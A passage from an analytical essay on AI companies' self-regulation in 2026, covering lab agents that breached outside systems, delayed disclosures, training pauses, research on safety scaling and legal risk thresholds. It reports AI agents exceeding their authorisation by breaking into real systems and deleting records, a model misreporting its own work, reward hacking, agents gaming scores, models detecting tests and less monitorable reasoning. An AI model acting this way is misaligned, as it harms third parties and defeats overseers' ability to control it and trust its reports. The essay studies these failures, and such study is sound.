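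OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis alongside the company's own 37-page report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excluded the warning signs in May, which reflect worst on the company's management.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company told the government on 10 September, 84 days later.

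Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from official emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of old evaluation and training runs. The company therefore knew about the breach for at least the last 29 days of the 84-day delay, and probably didn't know for up to 55 days before that. It then emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency that runs Medicare noticed the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

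Better monitoring would have shortened the 55 days, but OpenAI chose the 29-day delay. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised, but he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. That counts in the company's favour, because it told an unaware victim about a breach it might have been able to keep quiet.

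By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. The government has set up a taskforce, plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI reported the breach without being ordered to, but most of the detail about who knew what and when comes from almost 100 pages of correspondence that a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request.

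### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic started looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, it suspended all cyber evaluations that day and had found three breached organisations by 24 July. It notified them on 27 July and disclosed the breaches publicly on 30 July. The State of AI, citing Anthropic's account, reports that the earliest breach dated from April and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything.

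In all three cases, an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it wasn't. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records. The third model stopped once it identified its target as real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

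Anthropic's first search missed a fourth breach, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. The company then widened the search from 141,000 records to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had been reckless. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

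Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, which made its models look worse and which nobody else had the records to make. But the July disclosure had misstated both the number of breaches and their cause. METR has since agreed to investigate all four breaches, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. On paper, that is a broader mandate than OpenAI gave its reviewers.

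The UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber testing, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) gives this count and adds that Meta had reported similar escapes in its internal testing. Google confirmed its May breaches in September, after a press report.

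| Case | Breach | Company's disclosure | Gap | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days | The victim's announcement and an OpenAI alarm |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days | OpenAI's search of old runs |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure |
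| Anthropic, fourth case | January | September | About 8 months | Record-gathering for METR |
| Google | May | September | About 4 months | A press report |

The gaps in the table include both the time a company took to detect an incident and the time it then took to tell the victims. The second period is a fairer measure of candour. OpenAI took about a day to tell Hugging Face but at least 29 days to tell Medicare, while Anthropic took three days to tell its first three victims. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Anthropic's three days are better evidence of good faith, because most of its victims did not know anything was wrong. OpenAI gave both the fastest notice and the slowest, which suggests that it had no settled rule for telling victims.

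### Pauses and withheld releases

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

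Some of the costs are public. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching old records for other incidents. At that rate the search costs about $46 million a quarter, which is less than 0.3 percent of the third-quarter revenue of Anthropic, a comparable rival. Delays to new models presumably cost more, but OpenAI hasn't given a figure for them.

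OpenAI paused even though its main rival hadn't agreed to. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. The simpler economic models of a race don't predict that a company will slow down alone, but a company can bear a two-week delay without losing its place in the race.

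OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August the company had said that after its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, OpenAI missed its own deadline by a wide margin.

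OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, including routes to the live internet, and the company says it fixed the flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

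OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed frontier training until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had little way of telling whether the pause was still in force. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One flaw could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups have not verified the fixes.

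OpenAI has restricted products as well as training. It released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests, it went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

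The GPT-6.1 Astra case is the year's best evidence for voluntary restraint. OpenAI found the fault itself, before release, and gave up a launch that was only weeks away. But the decision became public days after the Medicare breach did, when another badly behaved model would have damaged OpenAI's reputation unusually badly. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so the interests of customers and the public coincided in this case.

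Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures the company took before and after the breaches. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use as faulty. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. After the breaches, it halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had resumed the evaluations and most of the training by 31 August.

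Public embarrassment can't explain the decisions in February and April, because none of the breaches was public yet. But Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the breaches happened. The company was spending heavily on safety and still didn't know that its models had been breaking into other people's systems since January.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has developed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Companies routinely have models they haven't released, so this one should count as evidence of restraint only if Anthropic says it held the model back for safety.

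### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Unlike a voluntary pause, Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June resulted from a US government order. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

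Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions after 18 days, in a letter dated 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

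This was the first known use of American export controls for such a purpose. It gives some support to the claim that existing law is enough, since officials stopped the sale of a frontier model without relying on an AI statute. However, if Anthropic's account is right, they didn't give the company their detailed reasons, and a developer can't easily prepare for a standard it has never seen. A statute could require officials to state their evidence. The order also addressed misuse of a released model, so it did nothing about the breaches already happening in tests.

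### What moved the companies to act

On a favourable reading, self-regulation largely worked. No public order required OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's searches. The companies spent money and engineering time, and told victims who might otherwise never have found out. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. This openness has won over some critics. Thezvi was sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, but admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was wrong, because the company revealed alarming information that it "did not have to disclose".

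The order of events supports a less favourable reading. Hugging Face noticed an attack and announced it. OpenAI then traced the attack to its own models and said so publicly, which prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI's wider review also found the Medicare breach. Most of the summer's disclosures therefore followed from one attack, which a victim reported first. OpenAI's alarm did go off independently on 19 July, and the company might have traced the attack without help. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had searched its old records thoroughly until there was a public scandal.

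OpenAI's explanations of its August measures are not entirely consistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It later said that by pausing after the incident, it had acted on its commitment to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. Both could be true, since the company was also worried about Astra. But if OpenAI would not have paused without the incident, it acted on the commitment only after its models had harmed another company.

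The companies have also said that acting alone is not enough. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic said that a company can decide for itself to put safety before speed, but that pacing the whole industry requires coordination with government. It wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) then set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two need competitors or governments to take part.

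OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in the same month, and at the Australian inquiry Kwon supported a legal duty to report breaches. Such requests may serve a commercial interest, as Ferguson suspects, but a reporting duty would be an odd way to keep out competitors because it is easy to comply with. At the time, it would also have embarrassed OpenAI more than almost anyone. It seems more likely that the company expected such a law anyway, or had concluded that it had judged poorly when to tell people.

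On balance, the cases give good reason to think that these companies will repair a serious fault once they know about it, even when doing so sets back their own interests. They give much weaker reason to rely on the companies to find the fault in time or tell victims promptly. A legal deadline for reporting could have removed most of the 29 days that Medicare waited to be told after OpenAI knew. It would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI knew, because that would have required a duty to monitor internal tests. Neither duty was needed for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

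### Cases that nobody has disclosed

All of this evidence comes from incidents that somebody chose to reveal or happened to notice. Two of the first three victims in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, and OpenAI accepts that Australia might never have found the breach. There are probably other incidents that neither the victims nor the developers know about. Incident counts are also a bad way to compare companies, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of records will find more incidents than a developer that never looks. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but that assurance depends on how thorough its search was.

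The record of pauses has a similar weakness, since it consists mostly of companies' own statements. Outsiders can see that a product isn't on the market, but not whether a training run has stopped. A company that quietly abandoned a dangerous run would also get no credit for it, so the public record may leave out some restraint as well as some failures.

There is also no comparison group to show how OpenAI would have behaved in the same summer under a strict licensing law, or under no law at all. The events of 2026 didn't test voluntary practice alone, because California already required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents. That requirement may have encouraged some of the disclosures that look voluntary, and the companies' public statements don't show how much influence it had.

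## Experiments on whether safety research keeps pace with capability

The innovation-led case assumes that continued research will solve the problems that existing law doesn't cover. Customers will pay for some of this research, because they want models that follow instructions, make fewer errors and resist manipulation. Other properties, such as refusing to help a terrorist or behaving as well unobserved as in tests, mainly protect people other than the customer. The assumption is convincing only if research improves these properties too.

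### Safety scores and capability scores

If models became safer as they became more capable, competition to build more capable models would also make them safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. For each of 26 chat models, they combined results on 12 general benchmarks, in subjects such as maths and medicine, into one capability score. They then ranked the same models on safety benchmarks and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means that the most capable models are also the safest, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

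| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

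Ren and colleagues meant this as a criticism, and they call it "safetywashing" when developers present a gain in capability as progress on safety. But the high correlations also support the innovation-led side, since they suggest that competition to build better models reduces some kinds of error. The negative correlations are a problem for that side, because the more capable models were more inclined to flatter users and to choose harmful strategies in games, even though they were better at recognising right and wrong.

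Whether safety research appears to keep pace with capability can also depend on the measure used. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a 95.5 percent correlation with the model's accuracy and the other 20 percent, so a company could report whichever made its progress look better.

Later studies have mostly found a weak link between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10, so capability accounts for roughly 1 percent of the differences in safety between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that capability accounted for just under 10 percent of the differences in resistance to attack.

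In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models tended to complete more simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models, so it is weak evidence that capability makes models less safe. Equally capable models from different developers often differed in safety, as one would expect if safety depended on each developer's choices, but the study can't establish the cause.

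Safety can also improve more slowly than capability. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examines 18 open models that plan physical actions. As the models got larger, their awareness of safety improved about one sixth as fast as their ability to make workable plans. The larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests newer models on scenarios about human rights, gives Claude Opus 4.8 a capability score 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's but a slightly worse score for avoiding harm.

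Some evidence points the other way. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, larger models were safer in all five model series compared. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but in the next generation the larger model was slightly less sycophantic. A link between larger size and worse behaviour can therefore disappear from one generation to the next, though the study can't confirm what Google changed.

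AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Deliberate safety work achieved this improvement. But AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and progress outside biological misuse was much more limited.

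### Whether safety work grows faster than the models

Even if effort produces safety, the effort required might grow faster than developers can supply it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring this separately for each risk:

safety effort needed = *a* × *N*^α,

where *N* is the size of the model, *a* is a constant, and the exponent α shows how quickly the work grows. If the safety budget grows in proportion to the model, the developer can keep up when α is below 1 and falls behind when it is above 1. For a model ten times larger, the work grows about threefold if α is 0.5 and about sixteenfold if it is 1.2.

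The first measurements are fairly encouraging. Canale reanalysed public data on training small models to resist attacks and found an exponent of 0.60, where a value below 1 means that the safety work grows more slowly than the model. In his own tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. The exponent was 0.48 for reducing the risky dispositions that models stated and 0.89 for sycophancy, but the sycophancy estimate is too uncertain to show whether the work grows more slowly than the model. These results come from one researcher's work on open models, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems.

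He also planted a hidden behaviour in the models, set off by a particular trigger. When the training used that trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. General safety training done without knowing the trigger failed at four of the five model sizes. This is a small test of an artificial fault, but it suggests that finding a problem may be much harder than fixing it.

Canale proves that, in the long run, the total work depends on the fastest-growing risk that developers try to correct, rather than on the average. Suppose two risks each need 10 units of work today, and that work grows with model size by exponents of 0.5 and 1.2. If the model becomes 100 times larger, the first risk needs 100 units and the second about 2,510. A budget that also grew a hundredfold, from 20 units to 2,000, would fall about 610 units short, even though the average exponent, 0.85, is below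 1. Research could therefore succeed on most risks and still fail to keep pace overall.

### The experiment with automated researchers

The strongest evidence for the research premise comes from an Anthropic experiment published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which had AI agents try to make other models safer. The ten target failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Customers clearly benefit from fixing some of these, such as hallucination, but fixing others mainly protects outsiders. Success on all ten would show that research, if somebody does it, can improve safety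 properties the market underpays for.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. If a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared the results and tried again. They could not use test questions for training or have a stronger model supply the answers.

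Chen and colleagues measured success as

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that improved from 40 to 85 out of 100 would have closed 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results using a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 90 percent of the gap on one and 10 percent on the other gives an overall score of 30 percent, where an ordinary average would give 50. An agent therefore had little to gain by excelling at one test and neglecting the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

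Anthropic reports that the agents reduced all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Tests with Petri, a tool that examines models in simulated conversations, showed improvements on almost every failure. The researchers hadn't used Petri to select these methods, so its results are better evidence of a real change in behaviour than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

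Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety research up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and received 30 ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 percent. Comparing the agents with the human average overstates their advantage, because Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

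The comparison also favoured the agents. They could test a method, learn from the result and improve it, while the humans had one attempt each. The winning automated method was the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

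The agents relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique. But giving an agent a human researcher's idea as a starting point made no measurable difference, perhaps because the agents already had enough good ideas from the published literature.

In a smaller test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on the same kind of Petri audit that measured the result, and the test covered only ten failures. Opus 4.8 also scored only two points higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index (158 to 156), so the result is weak evidence about whether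 a model could make a much more capable successor safe.

Other work suggests the same conclusion, though much of it also comes from Anthropic. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), produced through Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by the company itself. Neither is an independent replication of the August result, but Anthropic has released the code for that experiment so other groups can check it.

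Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Claude's reasoning still tended to reveal them, but it warns that future models' reasoning might not.

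A more basic objection applies even to honest agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of safety research have no clear test of success. People find this work hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately choosing failures that existing benchmarks measure, so their results may not extend to research that is harder to check.

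### Whether developers can trust their tests

Benchmarks are useful only if models behave the same way outside them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported that training models not to scheme (covertly pursue unintended goals) reduced bad behaviour. The models also became more aware that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they recognised a test, and a better score alone can't show how much.

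Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that by February 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts and concludes that current oversight methods largely work, but depend on features of today's systems that are likely to erode. The experts disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest would remain honest in real use.

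One of those features is that many models write out their reasoning in text that people and monitoring software can read. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in how well this text could be used for monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI said the findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, it found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

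OpenAI's evidence suggests that Astra behaves better than its predecessor but is harder to check. Customers benefit directly from better behaviour, but readable reasoning matters more to the people who have to find out whether that behaviour is real. The breaches of 2026 showed how important it is to find faults early.

### How much effort goes into safety

Fixing a failure that researchers can already measure may be cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that running one agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors for training or the people who built the benchmarks. At that price, even a company with little commercial reason to fix a failure might do so.

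Figures for the resources companies actually devote to safety are scarce and measure different things. Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent for safety work covers only research computing power in one sample week, which may not be typical, and leaves out salaries. It is close to the 5 percent that Gan used as a starting point in his model of an AI race. OpenAI's figure of roughly 20 percent extra computing power for monitoring covers a single safeguard, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's.

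Any such share also depends on what counts as safety. If a company counts work on giving answers that users prefer, its total could rise sharply without any extra protection for outsiders. Measuring safety papers as a share of all AI research has the same problem. A useful figure would separate work that makes the product better from work the company would drop if it cared only about sales.

Time may limit progress on the harder problems more than money does. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them reliably. Capability researchers often get quicker feedback, so Chen and colleagues worry that safety could keep improving but still fall behind.

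### Later models and competing firms

A method that works today may stop working as developers continue to train the model or build its successor. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A more capable model may also fail in ways that were too rare or too minor in earlier models for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Chen and colleagues propose training a system to predict new failures from the history of earlier models, which could help only with failures that resemble past ones.

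Laboratory experiments also can't show what a company will do when safety is expensive. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced capability, so their experiment doesn't address the harder choice between a safer model and one that sells better. OpenAI may have faced that choice with Astra, for which it reportedly used a new and more efficient design. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

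Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. If less readable designs are cheaper to run, each company has a reason to switch to them until research makes readable designs as efficient.

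## Whether anyone can say what level of risk is too high

Even a perfect test shows only what a model can do, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. A law or company policy can set the limit by the amount of computation used in training, what the model can do, or the probability and size of a harm. It can also use a *realised-harm trigger*, which applies only after harm has occurred.

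### What the triggers measure

Compute is the easiest of these to check, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before it starts. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 53's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing power a model uses while working on an answer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe computing power used while answering as a growing source of improvement, so a model could become considerably more capable without crossing that threshold.

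Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025 but warned that the bill's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、米カリフォルニア州のAI規制法案「SB 53」を支持* (2025). Nine months later, in its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25. To exclude small companies, the rules would cover only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Anthropic also thinks dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a capability threshold might work better.

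A capability threshold is closer to the danger, but someone has to describe the capability precisely enough to test for it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI set a more exact threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. It was progress equal to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustained for several months. The company could check this against its own records, but only after the acceleration it was worried about had already lasted several months.

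A risk threshold needs to specify both how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill. A yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 50 people amounts to 0.005 expected deaths a year, while the same chance of one that kills 5 million amounts to 500. To hold both to the same expected toll, a government would have to require that the larger disaster have a yearly chance of one in a billion. None of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined stated a tolerance in this form. A company's choice of safeguards still implies some level of acceptable risk, but without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't examine that level or notice when it rises.

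Realised harm is easier to establish than risk because it doesn't have to be forecast. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for developers whose systems kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do at least $1 billion of property damage. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses similar figures to exempt developers from liability. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, under the bill, developers would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI backed the bill at the time, and Anthropic opposed it.

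This kind of trigger also comes too late if the harm is irreversible. The breaches of 2026 would not have set it off, since none of the incidents that leading developers had disclosed involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

People often summarise the threshold in these laws as 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. The statutes require *more than* 50 people or *more than* $1 billion, but the words around the figures matter more. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm on this scale in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

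- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, but adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage. This matters because an embarrassing but harmless incident could easily reduce a large company's market value by $1 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act (2026) repeats the two figures and the words "foreseeable and material".

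| Text | People | Damage | How likely or how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and FRONTIER Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable, imminent" |
| xAI's framework, for misuse | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | No probability |
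| OpenAI's framework, for "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No probability |

The company figures come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, and those for xAI and OpenAI differ by more than a factor of ten. The definitions in the table supply only half of a risk threshold, because they fix the size of the harm but leave its probability to whoever applies the law. One official could read "material" as 1 in 100 and another as 1 in a million, while "imminent" mainly concerns timing.

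The figure of 50 was also a late choice. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports a threshold of 100 or more in New York's original bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York then replaced its term, "critical harm", with California's definition. Matching definitions help companies that must obey both laws, but they don't show that 50 is the right number.

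In California and New York, the threshold mostly defines the dangers that developers must assess and report on, so the exact figure matters less than it seems to. In Anthropic's draft bill, the figure would determine whether the federal government could stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model only for a risk above the threshold, and that no other federal agency could suspend one. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

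An opinion piece in Zeteo goes too far in concluding that Anthropic thinks an AI model should be "permitted to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people". The figure limits one federal power, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the draft preserves state liability law, under which victims sue. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes the better criticism that the government couldn't block a model likely to kill only a few people, or one whose danger was fraud. California's definition is wider on fraud, since it includes theft by false pretence when a model acts without human oversight. But it still misses some repeated harms, because a model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of ten separate incidents would never reach the 50-person threshold.

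### Capability thresholds in use

SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own capability thresholds, so much depends on how companies judge particular models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model would reach the Critical level of hacking ability. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had therefore restricted work on Astra for 25 days because of a danger it hadn't confirmed.

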